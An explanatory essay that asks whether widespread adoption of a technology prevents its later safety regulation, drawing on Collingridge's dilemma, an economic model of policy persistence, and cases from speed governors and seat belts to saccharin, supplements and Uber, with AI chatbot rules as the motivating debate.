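# Does rapid, widespread adoption of a technology prevent its later regulation?

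## The claim and the dilemma behind it

Governments tend to write safety rules for a technology after people have begun using it. Some critics think this order of events can prevent the rules altogether. The strongest form of their claim is that once a technology has enough users, and enough firms making money from it, no government can impose serious safety rules on it. On this view, users will defend a product they like, companies will have the money and allies to defeat a bill, and the law will protect what people already own. Foreclosure here means that adoption makes a later safety rule impossible, rather than just weaker or slower to arrive.

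The claim is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence, usually with social media as the precedent. "We can't repeat the mistakes that we made on social media," Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said at a 2023 hearing (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He has since used the same lesson to argue for a bill that would ban AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) for minors, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*). California senator Adam Schiff was harsher about Congress's record, writing "We failed on social media (and still are)" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

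*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the claim. Luca Belli, who wrote it and co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, describes how platforms opened their data to outside researchers and later withdrew it, since no US law required them to keep it open. Privacy laws, where countries passed them at all, came long after the companies had settled on a business model. Belli sees AI firms in much the same position today, choosing and running their own safety tests and asking the public to trust the results. But widespread adoption did not rule out regulation in the case of social media. The European Union passed a general privacy law, and later a legal right of access for researchers, when the platforms were already enormous. Belli objects that privacy law arrived late and that advertising built on personal data has survived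 it.

Some calls for early AI rules do not depend on the claim. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for international guardrails, citing the pace of the technology and in particular the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If he is right, governments should hurry even if hardly anyone uses AI yet. The argument from adoption could be wrong without affecting his.

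### Collingridge's dilemma

Academic versions of the claim usually go back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, and his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time, because a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms and hard to change afterwards.

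Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the social changes that followed. By the time he wrote, the harms were obvious and change had become difficult. Croy restates the argument as a choice between two strategies that both fail. A government can act early, but must then rely on unreliable forecasts about new technologies, or it can react to harms as they appear, when the technology has become rigid.

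Collingridge's own wording was more careful than this. He wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control that is costly and slow is still possible, and he said only that impossibility is not rare, which falls short of claiming that widespread adoption always forecloses regulation.

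Collingridge saw entrenchment as the main source of rigidity. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A different kind of car, for example, may need different fuel, garages and refineries. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other causes that later writers tend to skip. Competition between firms or countries can keep them all improving the current design instead of exploring alternatives. Experts tied to an established industry become dogmatic when they face little independent scrutiny. In the 1930s, for instance, the findings of a single leading authority on environmental lead, Kehoe, came to determine a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Scale also matters, because projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are expensive to correct. Collingridge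 studied this problem in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle.

He also described what he called the hedging circle, mostly in relation to energy. To be safe, planners assume high growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so the predicted demand appears. The planners conclude that they were right, and that building more of the same kind of power station is safer than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered plants.

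Most of these causes concern engineering, money and habits of mind, and organised users and lobbyists play a small part. Edward Parson's law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a clearer political version, in which constituencies that have "accreted around the technology" and want it to continue obstruct late control. People have this version in mind when they worry about AI companies and their customers. It needs its own evidence, because a technology can be technically easy to change and politically hard, or the other way round. The maker of an online chatbot can alter it overnight for every user, so if safety rules for chatbots prove hard to pass, the reason will not be the one that made tower blocks hard to correct.

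### What most citations leave out

Genus and Stirling find that scholars of responsible innovation, a field concerned with steering research towards socially acceptable ends, cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work. The rest is largely about how to get out of the dilemma. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he asked how people could keep a technology changeable after it had spread. He called this quality corrigibility. By his definition, a decision is corrigible when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake costs little in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply.

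Practical advice follows from this. A system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few very large units. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, options with low fixed costs are better because less money is lost if they turn out badly. Several technical options should remain available at once. Collingridge wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies for as long as debate was possible, and to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps. Genus and Stirling add that governments should not lavish subsidies and tax breaks on a favoured technology.

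Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also read Collingridge as a critic of his own dilemma. They add that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This is a problem for anyone who uses the dilemma to argue that the chance to regulate a technology will soon pass.

The remedy has problems too. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell at the outset how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air for those effects either. Collingridge's advice therefore needs some of the foresight that he said nobody has. Croy's own, milder position is that prediction comes in degrees (people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car), and that it is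 enough for some of the options under development to be easy to correct. Parson makes the related point that a new technology may do harm by a familiar route, such as combustion or toxic waste, in which case regulators can foresee the harm even if the technology itself is unfamiliar. Genus and Stirling, who are broadly sympathetic to Collingridge, concede that he never explained how the people affected by a technology would get their way against powerful interests. They also think his preference for small steps fits badly with problems like climate change, which may need large and rapid ones.

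The dilemma therefore supports early AI rules less strongly than its popular version suggests. Its control half is a reason to act soon, but its knowledge half is a reason to expect that rules made soon will be bad ones. At an earlier Senate hearing on AI, Blumenthal said Congress had an obligation to act "before the threats and risks become real", as Gizmodo reported in *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Collingridge thought people at that stage know too little to choose well. Alex Ambrose believes this is already happening, in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose argues that many bills of this kind simply copy measures from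 social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, that were ineffective there. Readers can accept the general risk without sharing Ambrose's view of those measures. An early law in Collingridge's spirit would probably focus on making later correction easier, for instance by requiring firms to report incidents and admit outside inspectors, and would leave detailed limits until there was evidence to base them on.

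### Adoption, constituencies and the four outcomes

Adoption is the use of a technology by people and organisations. It can be broad, as when millions of people try a product that few of them would miss, or deep, as when a few hundred hospitals reorganise their work around a product they could no longer do without. Deep adoption may generate more resistance to a rule than broad adoption, even with fewer users.

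A constituency is a group of people or organisations with a stake in a technology, or in restricting it, who may act politically on that stake. According to Parson, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and diffuse and to fall on the public at large. One would therefore expect the technology's defenders to organise first. But people who have been harmed can also form a constituency, and wide adoption increases their number.

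Safety regulation means binding law that aims to reduce the harm a product does to its users or to others. It includes bans, design standards, compulsory testing, age limits, and privacy laws meant to protect people from what a product does with their data. It excludes voluntary promises by companies and taxes meant only to raise revenue.

When someone proposes such a rule for a technology already in wide use, there are four possible outcomes:

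- Blocked. The rule fails and nothing comparable takes its place. This is the only outcome that can support foreclosure, and then only if it lasts, because a bill that dies this year may pass in ten.
- Weakened. Lawmakers pass a rule with lower standards, large exemptions or little enforcement.
- Delayed. The rule arrives, but years after its supporters had a reasonable case for it. Many people may be hurt in the meantime, so this is a serious cost, but it shows that regulation remained possible.
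- Adopted largely intact.

A rule may come both late and weak. The natural comparison is with the rule its supporters first seriously proposed. This comparison is imperfect because supporters who expect a hard fight may ask for less from the start. A law can then pass unchanged even though the technology's defenders have, in effect, already weakened it.

### Why the claim is hard to test

The best-known cases are famous because they went badly, so they can make mass adoption look like a barrier to regulation even if it isn't. Suppose a hundred technologies spread widely and eighty later came under adequate rules. Someone who studied only the other twenty would find mass adoption in every case and might conclude that it prevents regulation, even though most of the hundred were adequately regulated. Collingridge's evidence may have this bias. According to Parson, it came mainly from the experience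 of the 1960s and 1970s, especially with nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, along with the longer history of the car. Parson concludes from the decades since that control often does come later. Social media is a single case, and the people who cite it in debates about AI chose it because they regard it as a failure.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction. A technology that a government stops early never reaches mass adoption, so it never enters the sample. And a writer who wants to show that regulation works can pick convenient cases as easily as a pessimist can.

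The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened with slower adoption, such as whether Congress would have passed a privacy law if Facebook had grown half as fast. Several things besides rapid adoption could explain why it did not. A very useful product spreads quickly, and people lose more when it is restricted, so rapid adoption and weak rules may share a cause without one producing the other. Harm may also take years to appear. When this latency, the time between exposure to a technology and the appearance of its harm, is long, regulation will come late even without industry lobbying. Some legislatures also pass few laws on any subject.

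It is unclear whether slower adoption would bring regulation sooner or later. Parson observes that as a harmful activity grows, it becomes easier to convince people that the risk deserves control. On that view, adoption creates both a technology's defenders and much of the case against it, so a technology that spread more slowly might have faced its first serious rules later.

Two kinds of evidence help a little. The first is comparison between places where people adopted the same product at about the same time but governments responded differently, as the EU and the United States did with social media. If adoption alone determined regulation, their laws should be similar. The second is the record of particular legislative fights, including who opposed a bill, what they threatened, and which lawmakers changed their votes. But Europe and the United States differ in far more than their treatment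 of platforms, and a lobbyist who takes credit for killing a bill may have opposed one that would have failed anyway.

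## How users come to defend a product against safety rules

People who buy a product learn to use it and rearrange their lives around it, which makes it harder to give up. Someone who buys a car in a city with good trams could at first give it up and lose only some convenience. Ten years later, the same person may live in a suburb that no tram reaches and commute to a job on the far side of town, so a rule restricting cars would threaten their home and job as well.

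People tend to mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. A ban passed after a product has spread takes away something people already have, so they may fight it harder than they would have fought an earlier ban, even if they have invested nothing in the product.

The users of a product are mostly strangers with no habit of acting together, so their anger alone doesn't change laws. A proposed rule can unite them by giving them all the same loss to object to and an agency to blame. The people the rule would protect seldom have anything so definite to organize around.

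### Why past adoption should matter at all

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) identifies a gap in this account for economic policy in general. Policy persistence is the tendency of a law, once passed or rejected, to stay that way for decades. The usual explanation is that the people who benefit from a policy form interest groups to defend it. But farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy were presumably strong enough to win it in the first place, so the earlier subsidy does not explain why they still have it. The same objection applies to technology. If a product's defenders would have beaten a safety rule anyway, the product's early spread did not cause the rule's defeat.

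Coate and Morris attribute this to sunk investment. In their model, a firm chooses between two lines of business in each of two periods, and switching between them costs money. A government policy makes one line more profitable. Before the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The politician wants money but also cares somewhat about society's total wealth, which the policy reduces, and so won't accept a contribution below a certain amount.

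Suppose the policy is a lax law that leaves a new product unregulated, with made-up numbers that meet the model's conditions. The firm earns 10 per period from an established product. The new product would bring in 14 under the lax law and only 7 under safety rules. Retooling costs 2 in either direction, and the unregulated product does 10 worth of harm to the public.

If the firm has not yet moved to the new product, it would earn 14 − 2 = 12 by retooling under a lax law and 10 by keeping the old product under a strict one, so the lax law is worth 2 to it. If the firm moved in the first period, it earns 14 under a lax law, but under a strict law it must retool to go back and earns 10 − 2 = 8. The lax law is now worth 6. The increase of 4 is twice the switching cost because the firm has already paid to switch and would have to pay again to switch back.

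The firm's earlier move also lowers the politician's price. If the firm has not moved, a lax law reduces society's total wealth from 10 to 2 (the firm's 12 minus the public's 10), a loss of 8. If it has moved, the total falls from 8 to 4, a loss of 4. A politician who values a unit of money in hand as highly as a unit of social wealth will therefore want at least 8 if the firm has not moved and at least 4 if it has. A firm that has not moved can offer only 2 and fails, but the same firm, having moved, can offer up to 6 and succeeds.

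The model also implies that a strict law passed early would last for the same reason as a lax one, because under the model's conditions the policy is in force in the second period if and only if it was in force in the first.

Those conditions are fairly demanding. The effect shrinks to nothing as the switching cost approaches zero. Voters must not respond by electing someone less open to the firm's influence. Most importantly, the firm must be the only one lobbying. Coate and Morris assume that each citizen loses too little to organise, and they acknowledge that the theory depends critically on this. An organised public would outbid the firm, because the harm to the public (10 in the example) is larger than anything the firm could lose.

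The model is also about a firm, and extending it to consumers takes some guesswork. Users have sunk investments too, such as equipment and skills, but they press politicians with letters and votes instead of contributions. Coate and Morris mention loss aversion as a rival explanation. They find it plausible in some instances, but object that it is hard to say in general what people will regard as the status quo. If sunk investment matters most, resistance should be strongest among users who have put the most into a product, whereas under loss aversion people may fight hard to keep something in which they have invested little.

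### Speed governors in Cincinnati, 1923

In the early 1920s, motorists were still a minority in American cities, and police, judges and juries tended to side with pedestrians, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. Cincinnati had speed limits of 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential districts, but drivers generally ignored them. So in June 1922 a committee of residents proposed requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would stop it from going faster than 25 miles per hour.

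The idea was popular at first. Historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for it. But when the city voted on the ordinance in November 1923, 14,012 people voted for it, a third of the number who had signed, and 92,427 voted against it, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*.

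Local car interests organised a large "vote no" campaign before the vote. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some big companies. The supporters had $1,392.66, all from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would keep visiting motorists out of the city, and estate agents predicted that property values would collapse. The opponents also reasonably pointed out that a speed governor has no effect when a driver shifts into neutral and coasts downhill.

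This was plainly an organised campaign, but it is less clear that it was a campaign of users. If motorists were a minority in Cincinnati as elsewhere, they could not have supplied 87 per cent of the vote. Many who voted no presumably had no car, and feared for the city's trade or thought the device wouldn't work. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed it, which suggests that support for the car already extended well beyond drivers. The spending gap of about five to one probably helped, but it is hard to believe it explains a margin of more than six to one.

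Norton argues that the vote, more than any other event, taught the car industry that it had to fight for a place in the city. In the following years the industry and its allies worked to shift responsibility for accidents onto pedestrians, partly by popularising the word "jaywalker". Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati in 1923 and 201 in 1934. Nobody knows how many of those people governors would have saved. The defeat settled the question of governors in Cincinnati, but Congress still passed a national car safety law in 1966.

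### The seat belt interlock, 1973 to 1974

New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. Marist Poll puts belt use at 11 to 14 per cent when the government tried to make people buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, preferred air bags, which work without any action by the people in the car, but technical and political obstacles delayed them. As a stopgap, NHTSA required new cars built without automatic protection from August 1973 to have an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up.

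At first the interlock greatly increased belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which observers at 138 sites found 59 per cent of drivers of interlock-equipped 1974 models wearing belts, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and light. NHTSA's own study of 19 cities put the interlock figure at 67 per cent. But the gains faded as owners learned to disconnect the system. *Auto Seat Belts*, a column on the site of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, mentions a study in which 41 per cent of drivers of 1974 models had found a way round it. The columnist had too, and complained that the law had forbidden the dealer to disable it.

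Others wrote to Congress. The "volume and vehemence" of the letters, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* put it, impressed the House, which voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion into people's lives, and urged everyone to wear a seat belt.

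Of the four cases, this one looks the most like a spontaneous revolt. Carmakers had little reason to start one, since the interlock was partly their idea. In 1970 Ford announced that it was developing such a device while arguing that belts could protect people as well as air bags did, according to *Safety Sells*, a history of the air bag from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Regulators rejected interlocks that September because they were inconvenient and might cause safety problems. The industry still benefited from the public's anger, because the 1974 law that banned interlocks also set up a procedure for Congress to block any future air bag requirement, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974).

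NHTSA had also made the revolt more likely. The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that the agency had funded before it imposed the rule, a trial with rental cars. About a third of its drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own cars. Carmakers had only about six months to install the device, and it had bugs that annoyed even people who buckled up, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

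Although the interlock rule was blocked, most states later required people to wear seat belts. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts. She offered to cancel the order if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Carmakers promptly set up an organisation to lobby for such laws. By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had belt laws, and belt use had risen from 14 per cent in 1984 to 62 per cent, as the Transportation Research Board reports. Congress eventually made air bags compulsory as well.

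The motorists of 1974 delayed the general use of seat belts but did not prevent it. If NHTSA's later estimate is right that each percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year, the delay led to many deaths. The motorists' letters also led to a limit that kept NHTSA from requiring a reminder sound longer than eight seconds. In 1976 NHTSA researchers tested the eight-second reminder in rental cars and found that 13.1 per cent of drivers buckled up with it and 12.8 per cent without it. When a petitioner asked for a stronger reminder in 1998, the agency replied that it had no authority to require a longer sound. The limit was still in force in 2004.

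### Saccharin, 1977

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. The agency had little choice, because the Delaney clause of a 1958 law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. The FDA estimated the danger at 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year, according to *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977). But it also tried to calm people by saying they would need to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' intake, and newspapers and the diet industry used this comparison to ridicule the ban.

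Within two weeks, shoppers were emptying the shelves. Time reported that one man asked a Houston supermarket for a thousand cases of Sweet'n Low, a saccharin sweetener, and that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices. Congress suspended the ban for eighteen months and required warning labels instead. It kept renewing the suspension, blocking the FDA eight times in all before the agency gave up, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *The sweet life*. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 then removed the warnings, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*.

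The industry ran its own campaign almost from the start. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984), a doctoral thesis with funding from the tobacco company Philip Morris, describes it in detail. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet food, hired a public relations firm and spent nearly a million dollars in less than a month. In newspaper advertisements, it listed officials to write to and told readers they had less than a week to be heard. Diabetes associations organised letters through their state branches. Soft drink bottlers warned members of Congress about jobs and warned broadcasters about lost advertising.

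Nobody can now say how many of the letters people would have written unprompted, but the run on the shops seems to reflect real alarm, since stockpiling does nothing to influence Congress. Cummings criticizes the industry's tactics but thinks they might have failed without "latent, but overwhelming public support". She also thinks the industry had created some of that support through two decades of advertising, which persuaded people that sweeteners helped them lose weight.

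The best comparison is the FDA's 1969 ban on cyclamate, another popular sweetener that also appeared to cause cancer in animals. The public did not revolt, and in a survey at the time 87 per cent of respondents said they were grateful to the government for protecting them. In 1977 only 16 per cent said so about saccharin, and 69 per cent thought officials had exaggerated the danger. Cummings argues that people accepted the loss of cyclamate because they still had saccharin, but would have had no substitute for saccharin. Drink makers had adapted quickly to the cyclamate ban, and Time's *Cyclamates' Sour Aftertaste* describes Royal Crown bringing out a new version of its diet cola almost at once. Public trust in government also fell between 1969 and 1977, so the lack of a substitute may not be the whole explanation. But it fits what happened in Canada, which acted against saccharin in the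 same month but kept cyclamate legal and let pharmacies continue to sell saccharin.

Sunk investment does not easily explain why users defended saccharin. Diet cola drinkers had invested almost nothing in the product but a habit. By Coate and Morris's logic they should have been easy to defeat, yet they were some of the angriest consumers in the history of American regulation. Loss aversion better explains their anger, as does the fact that they liked the product and could not replace it. Sunk investment does fit the companies. Cumberland Packing got 90 per cent of its business from Sweet'n Low and would have had to lay off most of its 500 workers without it.

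The ban also seems to have been a mistake. Later research found that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats does not apply to people, as *Why Was Saccharin Banned* notes, although Cummings believed in 1984 that newer studies had strengthened the case against it. User resistance therefore kept a useful product on sale when the regulator was wrong. But consumers resisted because they wanted the product, and they would probably have resisted just as hard if it had been dangerous. Many of them misunderstood the science, thinking the large doses made the experiment worthless, when such doses are a standard way to detect weak effects in small groups of animals. Public acceptance was no better a guide to whether a ban was justified. The public calmly accepted the ban on cyclamate, but by 1984, Cummings writes, studies had "virtually exonerated" it, and it was still illegal.

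### Dietary supplements, 1994

The campaign for the supplement law was a much more deliberate case of user mobilisation, in which a company tries to get its customers to press lawmakers on its behalf. App companies have since used the same tactic. In the early 1990s about 100 million Americans were taking vitamins, herbs and similar products. In 1989 doctors had linked one of these, the amino acid L-tryptophan, to 1,500 cases of a painful muscle and blood disorder and 38 deaths. Congress passed a law in 1990 that would require supplement makers, like food makers, to have solid scientific support for any health claim on a label. In 1993 the FDA published rules to carry it out.

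The rules took nothing off the shelves, as FDA commissioner David Kessler pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Gallegly Wages High-Potency War Over Vitamins* (1994). But the agency had also said it was considering whether to treat some amino acids and herbs as drugs or food additives, which would have meant much tougher safety standards. The industry used this to warn that the government would take away everyone's vitamins. A widely distributed brochure told customers to write to Congress "or kiss your supplements goodby". In a television advertisement, a SWAT team burst into the actor Mel Gibson's house and seized his vitamins.

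*The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes how advocates generated the letters through mail-order houses and 10,000 health food stores. Stores laid out model letters for customers to copy, and some offered customers a discount for taking part or a free phone line to Congress. On a national "blackout day", many stores refused to sell the products supposedly under threat. Senator Barbara Boxer of California received 35,000 letters on supplements in 1993, almost as many as on the economy and twice as many as on education. The industry also spent more than $2 million on conventional lobbying.

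Coate and Morris mention another popular explanation for policy persistence: organising gets easier once beneficiaries know who the others are. The stores brought people who took supplements together in one place, where an employee could explain the threat of regulation at the till. *Inside Sandy Gooch's fight to transform the supplement industry* (Elliott, 2024) describes how one Californian chain used its newsletter and conversations with shoppers to produce "countless letters".

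The customers' feelings were sincere. One of them, an 82-year-old retired engineer, had taken fish oil every day since a heart attack 42 years earlier and told the Los Angeles Times that people had to fight for their freedom. Consumers had beaten the FDA once before, in 1976, when Congress limited the agency's power over what supplements could contain. In 1993 the industry also gave customers a false idea of what the labelling rules would do. Some companies were uneasy about this, and the chairman of one large vitamin maker said that activists had "gone overboard".

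Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act in October 1994, without a dissenting vote according to *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*. The law classified supplements as foods and let makers sell them without the FDA's prior approval. Congress also presumed that everything already on the market was safe, as Taylor (2004) explains in *Botanical Supplements*. The industry had defeated a rule and also gained a law written largely to its liking. Sales rose from $8.8 billion in 1994 to an estimated $28.7 billion in 2010, according to *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*.

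Later regulation was modest. Since 2006 manufacturers have had to report serious harms to the FDA, as *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* notes, but the agency still does not have to evaluate a supplement before people can buy it. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of users helping to weaken safety rules for decades.

### What users will put up with

Four famous defeats help identify which rules provoke people, though not how often users resist. Users will let a government remove a product they like if they can easily replace it, as they did in the cyclamate ban. They will also accept a good deal of safety equipment, as the history of the seat belt shows. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection in new cars rather than force people to wear belts through interlocks or fines. Most of them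 didn't wear belts. They accepted safety rules for carmakers but disliked rules about drivers' own behavior.

In 1974 the seat belt buzzer enraged people almost as much as the interlock did. But in a much later survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, more than 80 per cent of respondents favoured stronger seat belt reminders, while only 32 per cent favoured an interlock. Reminders are probably more acceptable now because most drivers buckle up anyway and would seldom hear them. Other rules were largely responsible for this change in habits, which also changed the status quo that people defended.

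The belt laws of the 1980s don't fit this pattern so well. They required drivers to wear belts and fined those who didn't, which respondents in 1978 had said they didn't want, yet most states passed one within eight years. Lobbying by the car industry helped. The laws also bothered drivers less than a car that wouldn't start. In most states the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for some other reason. In 2002, belt use was 69 per cent in states with these weaker laws or none, compared with 80 per cent in states with stronger ones.

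The labelling rules for supplements left the products themselves alone, but users still revolted over what they believed the FDA was about to do. Most of them had heard it from the people who sold them their vitamins. Even a rule that takes nothing away from users can provoke a revolt, because the regulator doesn't control how companies describe it to their customers.

Rules designed mainly to avoid offending users also risk being ineffective. Saccharin users tolerated the warning label, which according to Cummings did not reduce sales. Drivers tolerated the eight-second buzzer, but it had no measurable effect. The air bag is more encouraging because it saves lives without requiring the driver to do anything, but not every hazard has a comparable solution.

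More users may not always mean more resistance. In 1994, people bought many of their supplements from independent health food stores whose owners believed in the cause. A larger share of American adults takes supplements now, but every kind of mainstream shop sells them, and many users shop at supermarkets, which have less reason to hand out letters to Congress. WholeFoods Magazine's *DSHEA at 30* (2024) asked whether the industry still had the cohesion to fight.

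## How companies turn growth into political protection

In 1993, the vitamin shops had to give customers a model letter and hope they would copy it out. An app company can send the same request to every customer's phone and direct each reply to the right legislator. Some companies now plan to mobilize customers this way before they have any. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) gave the practice its name. It defines a regulatory entrepreneur as a company that enters a business knowing that the law is an obstacle or is unclear, and makes changing the law a major part of its strategy.

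Most corporate lobbying is more defensive than this. American carmakers have long fought fuel economy standards, but their founders did not set out to overturn a ban on cars. Uber, whose app matches passengers with nearby drivers, came much closer to doing that. Many cities allowed only licensed taxis to carry paying passengers and kept the number of licences very low, and Uber proposed to offer much the same service without licences.

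Companies start by not asking for permission. Law tends to lag behind technology, so a company can argue that the people who wrote the taxi rules didn't have smartphones in mind. Barry and Pollman say that companies making this argument are not primarily concerned with whether it is correct. Uber reportedly ignored an order from San Francisco's transit regulators to stop operating, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, explained the reasoning using Airbnb, a site where people let rooms and homes to travellers. He expected Airbnb to be a viable global business with the majority on its side by the time rivals had complained and legislators had debated, amended and passed a law.

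The company must therefore grow faster than governments react, until it is "too big to ban". Uber sometimes paid part of its passengers' fares to keep prices low. Many firms lose money to attract customers, but Uber's customers would also complain if a politician took the service away, as saccharin's users had in 1977. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, found that UberX, the cheap version that uses drivers' own cars, entered 90 per cent of 208 American markets in the two years from the summer of 2013. A launch team typically needed about eight weeks in a city, and sometimes as little as four days.

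When a government objects, the company calls on its users. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent customers in the state the contact details of the official involved, who spent the weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Within 48 hours, the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. Uber had also hired a team of lobbyists, so it is hard to say how much the emails mattered.

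Some of the laws these companies attacked were bad. New York had added only about 1,000 taxis to its fleet of 12,000 in 75 years, which benefited the owners of taxi licences but made passengers wait. Barry and Pollman think companies like Uber can help the public by organising people who each lose a little from such laws. But Uber also pushed for less insurance and lighter background checks on drivers than regulators wanted, and Barry and Pollman think the public may have been better off with the stricter requirements.

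### Where the strategy should work

Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to suit businesses that can add users quickly and cheaply, such as software companies, but not advertising agencies. The company should also be in frequent contact with its users and know where they live, because legislators pay more attention to their own constituents. It helps if some users are rich, since studies of American policy find that laws are more likely to change when high earners want them to, and if others are poor enough to be sympathetic figures in advertisements.

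In 2015, Airbnb campaigned against Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals. The campaign's advertisements showed hosts who needed the money for child care or elderly parents, and they got more than 120 minutes of television time for every minute the measure's supporters got. The campaign's 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Voters rejected the measure by ten points.

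A law's penalties and the level of government that made it also matter. A company can treat a small fine as a business expense, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. Running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony in some states, which has made mobile payment companies less willing to test the rules. State and local laws are easier to challenge than national ones because campaigns cost less, change comes faster and a company can choose where to campaign. When Portland resisted, Uber launched in the surrounding suburbs so that the city's residents would notice the service.

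Popularity also helps companies more with politicians than with judges. The music-sharing service Napster and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, were both popular, but they were fighting federal copyright law in federal courts, and both went bankrupt. But the makers of video recorders won in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, though with a good deal of luck.

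Barry and Pollman drew these conditions from well-known cases and did not count how often companies tried the strategy and failed. Paik and colleagues provide a partial check on the political side. In American cities between 2011 and 2015, politicians who could easily lose their seats were less likely to ban ride-hailing than those who faced little electoral competition, as one would expect if they feared losing its users' votes.

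### What Uber's petitions achieved

The best evidence on user mobilisation comes from *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025), which covers ride-hailing in all 50 American states from 2012 to 2019. The paper records the years in which the companies asked users in a state to sign petitions for legalisation. Uber led every campaign, and its smaller rival Lyft followed. The paper also measures conventional lobbying, as the share of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for ride-hailing companies. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states.

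They looked at two outcomes. One was whether and when a state first passed a law that allowed ride-hailing. The companies wanted state laws because of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, and 64 cities had between them issued 130 local bans by 2019. The other outcome was how strictly the state protected passengers. Wen and colleagues gave each state one point for each of four rules that the taxi industry wanted and Uber opposed:

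- more insurance than the ride-hailing companies had agreed to in a 2015 deal with insurers
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- an extra commercial licence for drivers
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

States where Uber ran a petition were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing. But their rules to protect passengers were over 75 per cent stricter than those of similar states without a petition. When lobbying was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference across states and years), legalisation was almost 50 per cent more likely and the rules, by contrast, were about 20 per cent less strict.

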